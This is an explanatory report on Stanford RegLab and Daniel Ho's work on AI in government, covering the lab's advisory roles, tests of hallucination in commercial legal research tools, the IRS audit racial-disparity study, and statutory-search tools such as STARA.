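# Stanford RegLab and Daniel Ho's work on AI in government, law and regulation

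## What is RegLab, and who is Daniel Ho?

The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) is a research group at Stanford Law School that works with government agencies on artificial intelligence and data science. Its engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers build software for agencies, measure how well AI tools perform, and write about how governments should use and regulate AI. Daniel E. Ho, a Stanford professor of law and political science, is its founding director. The lab's partners have included the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US Department of Labor, San Francisco and Santa Clara County. In most of this work, the lab's researchers argue that nobody knows how useful an AI system is to a government or a court until someone measures it in actual use, which seldom happens.

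### Origins, people and money

Ho has directed RegLab since 2018, according to *Daniel E. Ho*, his profile in Justia's directory of lawyers. The fullest explanation of why the lab exists is on Stanford University's *Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*, a page from Stanford Impact Labs, the university program that helps fund it. The page argues that government lacks the capacity to apply modern scientific methods to its own work, and cites figures on taxes, unemployment payments and Clean Water Act compliance. Americans underpay their taxes by nearly $500 billion a year. The share of unemployment payments sent on time fell from over 90% to just above half in the pandemic, when as many as 46 million people relied on them. In 2020, between 60% and 75% of major facilities with Clean Water Act permits reported being out of compliance.

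All of these problems partly involve sorting cases: which tax returns to audit, which claims to pay first, which plants to inspect. A statistical model can rank many cases faster than staff can, which explains the lab's interest in these problems. But the pandemic example dates from after 2018, so the page probably gives the lab's current reasons for its work rather than its founders' original ones.

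Preeti Hehmeyer, the executive director, runs daily operations. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab Names Preeti Hehmeyer as Executive Director*, she previously managed research partnerships with state and local governments at Stanford's economic policy institute and served two terms on a city planning commission. New fellows join the lab each year, and the 2026 group comes from fields including law, mathematics and computational social science.

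Philanthropy funds RegLab's work, according to the lab's introduction, *The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab)*. In November 2023, Stanford Impact Labs announced a funding commitment to the lab in the first round of a grant stage meant to amplify existing projects. According to RegLab's news list, the Public Benefit Innovation Fund chose the lab in October 2026 for a project with Colorado and Maryland on unemployment insurance enrollment. Stanford University lists Ho as a member of Stanford Impact Labs' Investment Advisory Council for 2023–24, the period of the first award, though this does not show that he had any say in it.

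### How a partnership works

RegLab works with government agencies that have records and a legal duty but too few technical staff. The lab's staff can build and test models for these agencies, and in return the lab gets research questions that matter outside a university.

In one project, RegLab worked with Santa Clara County and Princeton to find racial covenants, the clauses in old property deeds that barred people from owning or living in a home because of their race. California law requires counties to deal with these covenants. RegLab led the development of an AI model to search the county's more than five million deed records. The partners announced the work in October 2024, and a research paper followed in February 2025. The lab calls such work a demonstration project, meaning that it solves one agency's problem and produces a method other governments can adopt.

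Agency staff can also be research partners. Thomas Hertz, a senior economist at the IRS, worked with the lab and in 2024 won a federal award for inventive evaluation. Ho has argued for more movement of staff between government and academia, and in March 2024 he co-wrote a *Washington Post* opinion piece urging wider use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows talent exchanges with the federal government. Stanford University's account does not cover the terms on which agencies share data or whether they may review results before publication.

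### Ho's training and *Government by Algorithm*

Ho earned a doctorate from Harvard in 2004 and a law degree from Yale in 2005, then clerked for a federal appeals judge in Washington. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho* lists the main subjects of Ho's scholarship as administrative law (the rules for how agencies regulate and decide cases), regulatory policy and antidiscrimination law. He has also won prizes for his statistical work, including one for the best paper in *Political Analysis*, a journal of quantitative methods, and several from computer science conferences.

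These interests came together in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. The report grew out of a Stanford Law School course, described in the school's *Administering by Algorithm*, in which teams of students each documented how a cluster of federal agencies used AI. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) published the report, *Government by Algorithm*, in February of that year. They canvassed the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found that 45% had experimented with AI. Agency technologists, rather than contractors, had built 53% of the uses profiled in the report. Stanford computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as technically sophisticated, but that figure may be low because public information on many of them was too thin for a firm judgment.

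These numbers are project counts and grades of technique, and they do not measure whether the tools worked. The summary also states that AI was already improving agency operations, which a count of projects cannot establish. The figures describe agencies before chatbots became everyday software.

The most durable idea in the report by Engstrom and colleagues is that an agency adopting an AI tool should hold back a random sample of cases for people to decide without it. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims and randomly sets aside 500, which should therefore resemble the rest. If examiners who use the tool deny 40% of claims and examiners without it deny 30%, differences between the claimants are unlikely to explain the gap. Either the tool is making mistakes or staff are deferring to it too readily, a habit known as automation bias. The comparison shows that the tool changes decisions,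 but the office would still have to review some of them closely to learn which are right.

The Conference commissioned the report, but according to a disclaimer, its opinions and recommendations are the authors' alone. Ho is a named author of the summary that contains the hold-out proposal. He also co-wrote the chapters on Social Security and on patents, and he was the sole author of the chapter on bias. David Freeman Engstrom, another Stanford law professor, wrote the chapter on transparency and accountability.

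### Four terms

*Government by Algorithm* calls its hold-out sample "benchmarking", a term that usually means something else in AI research. This difference matters for RegLab's later work.

Much of the lab's recent work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to questions asked in ordinary language. An LLM on its own answers from patterns learned in training, so it may have no access to a rule that changed last month. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents relevant to the question and an LLM then answers from them.

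A clerk in an unemployment office might ask whether a worker who quit to care for a sick parent can claim benefits. A RAG system searches the state's statutes and the agency's guidance, then gives a few passages to the LLM with the question. The LLM writes a reply that cites them. The search may return a repealed rule, or the LLM may misread a current one, and in both cases the clerk sees a confident answer with a citation. RegLab's studies of legal research tools measured how often such answers are wrong.

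A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare systems. For the clerk's tool, it might be 200 past questions that experienced staff have settled, scored by the share the tool gets right. Evaluation is any measurement of how well a system works, including in real use, with methods ranging from quality checks to randomized trials. A tool could score 95% on the benchmark and still do harm if clerks stop noticing its mistakes, or fail to help if checking its citations takes as long as looking up the rule. The 2020 hold-out sample is therefore an evaluation, despite its name.

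### The advisory posts

Ho was a public member of the Administrative Conference by April 2022. By May 2023, Ho was also a member of the Committee on National Statistics, part of the National Academies of Sciences, and Senior Advisor on Responsible AI at the Department of Labor. Stanford University's current biography describes all three roles in the past tense and lists two current ones, with the California governor's innovation council and the state's Emerging Technology Accelerator.

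Ho's most prominent appointment was to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the president. Stanford Law School announced the three-year appointment on April 14, 2022, in *Stanford’s Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor*. The first 27 members, all unpaid, included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, academics, and people from unions and nonprofits.

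NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) set out 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. It called for senior AI officials in every federal agency, adoption of a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. Ho served on two of the five working groups that drafted it, on trustworthy AI and on US leadership and competitiveness. The full committee then agreed on the text by consensus, and the report says it may not reflect each member's full opinion. It attributes no recommendation to Ho, and Ho's committee membership is weak evidence of Ho's personal view on any one of them.

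Ho's own publications are a better guide. Before joining the committee, Ho co-wrote a white paper on a "National Research Cloud", which resembled the computing pool the committee later endorsed. In November 2023 the committee recommended a pilot system for reporting harm from AI systems after their release. In June 2025 Gailmard, Spence and Ho also argued for such reporting in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, on the grounds that regulators would otherwise be guessing about risks.

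NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matches the committee's first-year proposals with passages in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order required each agency to name a chief AI officer, created a White House AI council and launched a pilot of the research computing pool. But the committee compiled this list itself, and the matches don't prove that its proposals influenced the order. The order itself ties the computing pilot to the recommendations of a different body, a task force set up for that purpose.

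The committee's last major work was a set of recommendations for the second Trump administration, covering ten areas. On AI in government, the draft, NAIAC (2025), proposed a federal framework for evaluating and testing AI models that would build on FedRAMP, the government's existing authorization program for cloud services. Members approved the draft in January 2025 and voted on the final version in March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025).

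A three-year term from April 2022 would have ended in April 2025. The committee seems to be dormant. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings. According to the page, NIST was still inviting nominations but provided the names of current members only on request. The law directing the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee remains in the US Code.

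California has since become the main place where Ho advises on AI policy. In June 2025, a state working group published a policy framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Stanford RegLab says that Ho and others from the lab "contributed to" the report, which was joint work, like Ho's at NAIAC.

### Adviser, builder and judge

A job advertisement from Stanford RegLab describes a team that both designs and evaluates programs, policies and technologies, whereas most consultants and auditors do only one or the other. Its director, Daniel Ho, also advises some of the governments the lab works with. While Ho was advising the Department of Labor on responsible AI, the lab was working with the department on prototypes for unemployment insurance. In September 2026, the lab became the independent evaluator of AskCA, a California state AI assistant for finding public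 services, and Ho sits on the governor's innovation council.

A good argument for the arrangement is that agencies rarely have the staff to run a trial, and an outsider who has never handled their records will struggle to design one. A team that has built such tools also knows how they fail. The lab has published findings that embarrassed a partner, the IRS. Its work on racial disparities in tax audits led the agency to overhaul how it selected returns.

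The worry is greatest when the lab tests something it made. In the new project with Colorado and Maryland, RegLab will develop, pilot and test the enrollment tool. A disappointing result would reflect badly on its own engineers and might make it harder to win the next grant or persuade another agency to share data. NAIAC's ethics rules required members to withdraw from matters in which they or their employer had a financial interest, but a researcher's stake in a tool is more often reputational, which such rules don't cover. Readers therefore depend on the study's design: whether cases were chosen at random to get the tool, whether the team set its measures of success in advance, and whether anyone outside the lab can check the results. The worry is smaller for the AskCA work, because the lab is judging a tool it did not present as its own.

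## How often do AI legal research tools get the law wrong?

Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for citing cases that do not exist. RegLab first measured the problem in *Large Legal Fictions* (January 2024), in which Matthew Dahl and others asked general-purpose LLMs specific legal questions. The preprint reported hallucination rates of 69% to 88%, according to *Hallucinating Law*, a post from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which worked with RegLab on the study. A later version, which the lab's next study cites, gives averages of 58% to 82%.

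*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall with newer models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. From late 2023, both sold tools that use RAG to look up legal documents before answering. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", apparently meaning invented cases and statutes. Neither company published evidence for its claim.

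### The 2024 test

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first systematic test of these claims. Dahl and Ho were both on the team. The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them with the Open Science Foundation on March 22, 2024, before the test began, so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad. (They had already tried one, on abortion law.) The questions fell into four groups:

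- 80 were general research questions, such as bar exam problems and questions about what a court held in a case.
- 70 depended on place or date. One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals region, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that mere negligence by the government can violate due process rights.
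- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The team pasted each question into the commercial tools by hand and scored every answer for correctness and groundedness. An answer could be correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it was correct, the scorers also checked whether its citations supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision on that right, is grounded. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and "yes" with no citation is ungrounded.

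An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. It counts as accurate if it is correct and grounded, and as incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. To check the scoring, a fourth scorer who had not discussed the work with the first three rescored 48 answers and agreed with them on 85.4%.

| Tool | Test dates in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
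| Lexis+ AI (first generation) | March 22–April 22 | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | March 22–April 22 | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | May 23–27 | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The researchers also tested an April 2024 release of GPT-4 without a legal database, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three products. RAG therefore seems to help, though less than the advertising suggested.

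Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column largely because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of its complete answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Complete answers from the two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers have more room for error, since a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

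The definition matters because a citation to a real case can still mislead. The team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision by a federal court in Virginia. The case exists, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in a narrow sense, and a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have found nothing wrong. But Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the tool's summary implied that Judge Ellis did. The search had probably matched "Luther" to the plaintiff, William Luther.

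Other errors were just as hard to spot from the answer alone. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which no state court can do. In several answers the tool relied on an overruled case without citing it, so the reader had no link for checking the point most likely to be false.

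Magesh and colleagues also estimated what caused the hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents but misread them. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

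### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The team had instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on Thomson Reuters' guides for practitioners and has no direct access to cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported critics' objection that the products being compared were too different. One critic, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool a question from the paper about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. The tool correctly answered that she had not dissented. However, the paper had used that question only as an illustration and did not count it in the scores.

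Thomson Reuters said that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ho told LawNext that the company had refused three requests for access to the right one, "which illustrates a core point of the study". Thomson Reuters then gave the team access, and an updated paper followed in early June. The criticism of the first comparison was fair, but the corrected one did not help the company much, because Westlaw's tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

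Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied in a post, which Artificial Lawyer covered on June 10 in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Dahn welcomed independent testing but said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Thomson Reuters had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had found more errors because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

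This objection has some merit. Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to be challenging and say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers' queries go wrong in general. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. But odd questions do not explain the results well. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which were probably the oddest group. The scoring there was lenient, though, because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct. Hallucination rates stayed high on general research questions, including those from the bar exam.

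The 90% figure is also harder to check than the 42%, because Thomson Reuters published it without the test questions or a definition of accuracy. If its graders accepted correct answers that lacked citations, part of the gap between the two figures comes from scoring. Even at 90%, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, so a lawyer would still have to check every answer. Dahn also tells customers in the post not to use the tool as a replacement for thorough research.

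LexisNexis mainly disputed the definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on the term and had never contacted the company. He said LexisNexis's own analysis indicated a much lower rate, but he gave no number. The company also used the study in its marketing. LexisNexis's *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the product's lead over Ask Practical Law AI and says the company promises "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The Wilgarten answer could satisfy that promise, since the case it cited was real, but lawyers who read the advertisement probably expected more. Pfeifer's stronger point was that a second generation of Lexis+ AI had come out in late April, after the tests, so the 17% figure does not apply to that version.

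In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024), Dahn argued that the debate had ignored how much harm errors do and how useful a partly wrong answer can be. The complaint is reasonable, and neither the Stanford test nor the company's reply resolves it. A proper test would have lawyers research the same questions with and without the tool, then compare the time they took and the errors left in their work. At least some users do not check the tools' answers. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

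### Unemployment law in fifty states

RegLab next tested the two vendors on questions drawn from the work of the US Department of Labor. Every year, the department's attorneys spend more than six months compiling a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. This is a statutory survey, a search of legal codes for every provision on a subject. Emaan Hariri and Ho turned the comparison into a benchmark called LaborBench, with the department's findings as the answer key. Both vendors sell AI tools for such surveys, and LexisNexis advertises results "in minutes".

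*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench, such as whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The commercial products were Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey function of Protégé in Lexis+ AI, in versions available before publication. These are different features from the chatbots tested in 2024, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether either company's tools improved. The paper also tested STARA, RegLab's own statutory research tool, and included the best general RAG system from Hariri and Ho's earlier work for comparison.

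| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| STARA, corrected answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 91% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions a system got right. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that it found. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one score, which is low if either of them is low:

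F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

For Lexis+ AI, this gives 2 × 0.69 × 0.29 ÷ (0.69 + 0.29), or 0.41. The tool was right on 64% of the questions but missed 71% of the provisions it should have found. Missing provisions is a serious fault in a survey, because a lawyer looking for every state with a certain rule has no reason to recheck the states left off the list. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong.

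Afane and colleagues also report that both commercial tools scored below a baseline that answers "yes" to everything. They give the baseline's F1 as 67% in their table and 73% in their text, but both figures seem too high given their error counts. STARA had 181 false positives, which at 76% precision and 87% recall implies about 660 true "yes" cases, or 40% of the questions. Always answering "yes" would then produce an F1 of about 57%, below Westlaw's 64%. By the same estimate, however, always answering "no" would be right about 60% of the time, slightly more often than Westlaw's tool was.

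STARA's lead should be read more carefully, because some of the researchers had helped build it. The team ran STARA on state unemployment codes with keyword filters tailored to each batch of questions. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of each question's background. Paying customers face the same limit, so it is fair to count it against the product, but the result may understate what Westlaw's underlying system can do. The limit doesn't explain LexisNexis's result, because its tool accepted every question with its full context.

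The rise from 83% to 92% comes from errors in the government's answer key. On the question about starting a business, STARA found nine of the ten states on the department's list and five others. Of those five, Maryland and Vermont had active programs that the attorneys had missed, California and Washington had laws authorizing a program but did not run one, and Minnesota had a program that the researchers judged equivalent.

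But the team had limited resources and focused its corrections on STARA's apparent errors. Lexis+ AI found two of the same five extra states, and those answers still count as wrong in its 64% score. STARA's 83% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with the commercial tools. The 92% is probably a little high, because STARA and the department may have made the same mistake on some questions, and a review of their disagreements would not reveal it.

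### AI in court filings

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with citations fabricated by AI, and the number is rising each year. They also tested whether AI could catch such errors. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, found 84.4% of the errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs, with an F1 of 55%. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

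Fabricated citations reveal AI use only when filers fail to check them. To estimate how many filings involve AI, researchers at RegLab and Stanford HAI studied complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts, and published the results in November 2026 as *Detection Objection*. Software for detecting AI text performs poorly on such documents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which makes AI text harder to distinguish, and the makers of commercial detectors may not have trained them on legal text.

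One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County as AI-written, depending on its settings. Detectors typically give each document a score, and the user decides how high a score counts as AI-written. If human and AI documents get similar scores, a small change in that cut-off can reclassify a large share of them.

To calibrate the detectors, the researchers needed filings known to involve AI. They found them in legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of cases where judges accused or admonished parties over fictitious citations. The team combined these filings with controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A method called ScoreMix uses detector scores to estimate what share of new filings look more like those with fictitious citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. It estimates a rate for a whole court, which is easier than proving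 that AI wrote a particular complaint.

By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints examined that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) noted that the estimate leaves out debt collection cases. The share in San Francisco was also above a third. The increase was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) from Focal News, a local news site. About a third of complaints filed by attorneys also showed signs of AI.

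Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative, which is plausible. People who file invented citations have probably edited the AI's text very little, so a method calibrated on their filings may miss people who rewrite it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The article also warns that detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated more often when the writer's first language is not English. Some of these writers will be suing without a lawyer, so the 72% may be less reliable than the overall trend.

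Ho told reporters that AI drafting could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but also worried about arguments that are unreliable even though they cite no invented cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford HAI policy fellow who did not work on the study, suggested that later research test whether AI helps these litigants win.

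## What happened when RegLab built and tested AI with government agencies?

RegLab's agency projects have produced some strong test results and changes in policy, but very few measurements of whether the public was better off.

### Racial disparities in tax audits

In its best-known project, RegLab examined software that the IRS already used to choose whom to audit. The IRS neither collects data on race nor uses it in this software. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Ho co-supervised the study. The team, which included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, analyzed about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The Treasury reviewed the results to protect confidential information about taxpayers and audit methods.

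The team estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighborhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the name or neighborhood is among Black people and among everyone else. If 12% of the population is Black, the overall odds that a taxpayer is Black are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. For a taxpayer whose first name is three times as common among Black people, surname twice as common and neighborhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 3.27, a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which the researchers concede is probably false. They therefore checked the estimates for about 2.5 million taxpayers against North Carolina voter records, in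 which people had stated their own race, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

The team then estimated the gap in two ways. The first method counts the taxpayer above as 77% Black and 23% non-Black. This blurs the two groups and understates the gap, giving audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a difference of 0.81 percentage points. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, then compares the two ends of the line. It overstates the gap, at 1.34 points, because people with distinctively Black names may also have lower incomes, and this method counts any effect of income as an effect of race. The North Carolina records supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits on the true gap.

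Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and can produce a cash refund. Computers chose most of these audits without human review, so staff prejudice is unlikely to explain the gap. The IRS also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants with similar amounts of underreported tax, so differences in underreporting don't fully explain it either.

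To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show what people owed even if the normal process would have skipped them. The team ranked the EITC claimants in this sample in several ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45%, the actual audit rate for claimants in 2014.

| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
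|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to total underreported tax. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not qualify. The team estimated that 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns had this error. Credit rules that treat unmarried couples differently may explain part of that difference. The largest sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. The amounts could be larger because hidden income, unlike an overclaimed credit, is not limited by the maximum credit.

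The IRS keeps its selection methods secret, so the simulation cannot prove how the agency's software chose returns. But choosing returns by predicted overclaiming closely reproduces the actual audit rates, and public documents describe the main EITC program as a search for people who do not qualify for credits. The quality of the predictions probably mattered too, because the actual gap was wider than choosing returns by true overclaiming would produce. The IRS later said that missing Social Security numbers for parents, especially Black and Hispanic fathers, had made it harder to confirm children's eligibility and had probably raised the relative audit rate for Black taxpayers.

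By the paper's figures, auditing for predicted total underreporting instead would cost the IRS roughly $310 more per return and find about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, though the IRS would not collect all of it. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Staffing is probably a harder constraint than money, since business audits take longer and need better-trained examiners.

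### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden about the "apparent racial disparity" and a plan to address it. In September, the IRS (2023) told Wyden that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised to substantially reduce mail audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live. It was piloting two other ways of selecting returns and promised to publish the results.

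The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) later checked the agency's progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). TIGTA found that the division that handles most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model. One of its pilots, which began in August 2024, selected returns by business expenses to test the study's argument about changing the target.

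But in May 2025 the IRS still had no results to show whether the racial gap had narrowed and had set no numerical goal for narrowing it. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

The fall in audits may have left the relative racial disparity unchanged. If every claimant's chance of an audit fell by 53%, the 2014 rates would drop from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for others. The gap in percentage points would roughly halve, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of others. Fewer audits do help honest claimants, because the IRS typically freezes refunds during an audit. TIGTA reported no measurement of this plausible public benefit, and fewer audits may also let more false claims through.

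### Finding reports that nobody needs

Legislatures often order agencies to write regular reports and then leave the requirement in place for decades. STARA, the RegLab tool that outscored Westlaw and Lexis+ AI on unemployment law, can find these requirements across a whole legal code.

STARA works in four steps. It first splits the code into separate provisions and records the location of each, such as its title, chapter and section. It then adds the definitions and cross-referenced text that a provision depends on. A filter removes provisions that are unlikely to matter, and an LLM classifies the rest. For example, a made-up provision might read, "The Director shall submit it to the Board by March 1." On its own, the sentence does not identify the director or the document. With the chapter heading and preceding subsection attached, an LLM can identify the document as an annual report. An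 ordinary RAG system retrieves only a few passages that resemble the question, which is a poor way to find every example. STARA's weak point is the filter, because a provision that is wrongly removed never reaches the LLM.

RegLab tested the tool in 2025 with San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu's office. According to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026), the findings led to legislation that "streamlined" over a third of the city's reporting requirements. That figure may include reports that were merged or required less often, as well as those that were eliminated.

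The lab then scanned 500 million words of law from all 50 states for reporting requirements, commissions and fees. Requirements were more common in Democratic states, but the difference was small relative to the total number of requirements. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, drew on this work in an executive order directing agencies to remove outdated requirements, burdensome fees and unnecessary reports. One New York law still required the Board of Regents to report on action against "subversive" teachers, under a measure that the Supreme Court had found unconstitutional in 1967.

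Few reports are as plainly obsolete as that one, and STARA can find a requirement without showing whether anyone needs the report. The evidence on value comes from elsewhere:

- In California, 30% of ongoing reports may never have been completed. The state's reporting requirements grew by 400% between 2000 and 2025.
- Maryland agencies named 20% of their reports as candidates for elimination or merger. Reading the state's reports could take up to 14 weeks, one week longer than the legislative session.
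- One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost over $870,000, while others took a few hours and drew thousands of views.

These figures support reviewing the requirements, but they are weak evidence that any particular report is worthless. An agency may have failed to file a report because it was pointless or because it would have been embarrassing. Agencies also have an interest in calling these reports unnecessary, since many exist so that legislators can check on the agencies. Views and downloads are more objective, but a report with ten readers can matter a lot if one of them is drafting a budget. A better test would be to check whether a random sample of reports marked for deletion had been used in hearings, bills, lawsuits or news coverage.

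Stanford HAI does not say how many staff hours the San Francisco changes saved or whether any public service became faster. RegLab's model state law would help with future decisions by making reporting requirements expire automatically and having agencies track each report's costs and benefits. California is more cautious and is turning paper reports into digital dashboards where possible, which keeps the information available.

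### Unemployment claims with missing facts

A legislature can correct the mistake of deleting a useful report, but a wrong decision on an unemployment claim can leave someone without income, or facing a demand months later to repay money. Adjudicators, who decide these claims, often have to ask the worker or the employer for more facts before they can apply the law.

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can identify when they need more facts. They wrote 250 questions based on training materials from the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment. They left out one or more facts needed for a decision in 56% of the questions, so that the right answer was "inconclusive".

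Their own method, called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes an LLM look for gaps before it decides. If R is the set of legal requirements and F the facts of the case, the set of missing requirements is:

G = {r in R : F does not satisfy r}

SPEC should decide the claim only if G is empty. One LLM agent lists the requirements, a second compares them with the facts, and a third reviews the result and can overrule the second.

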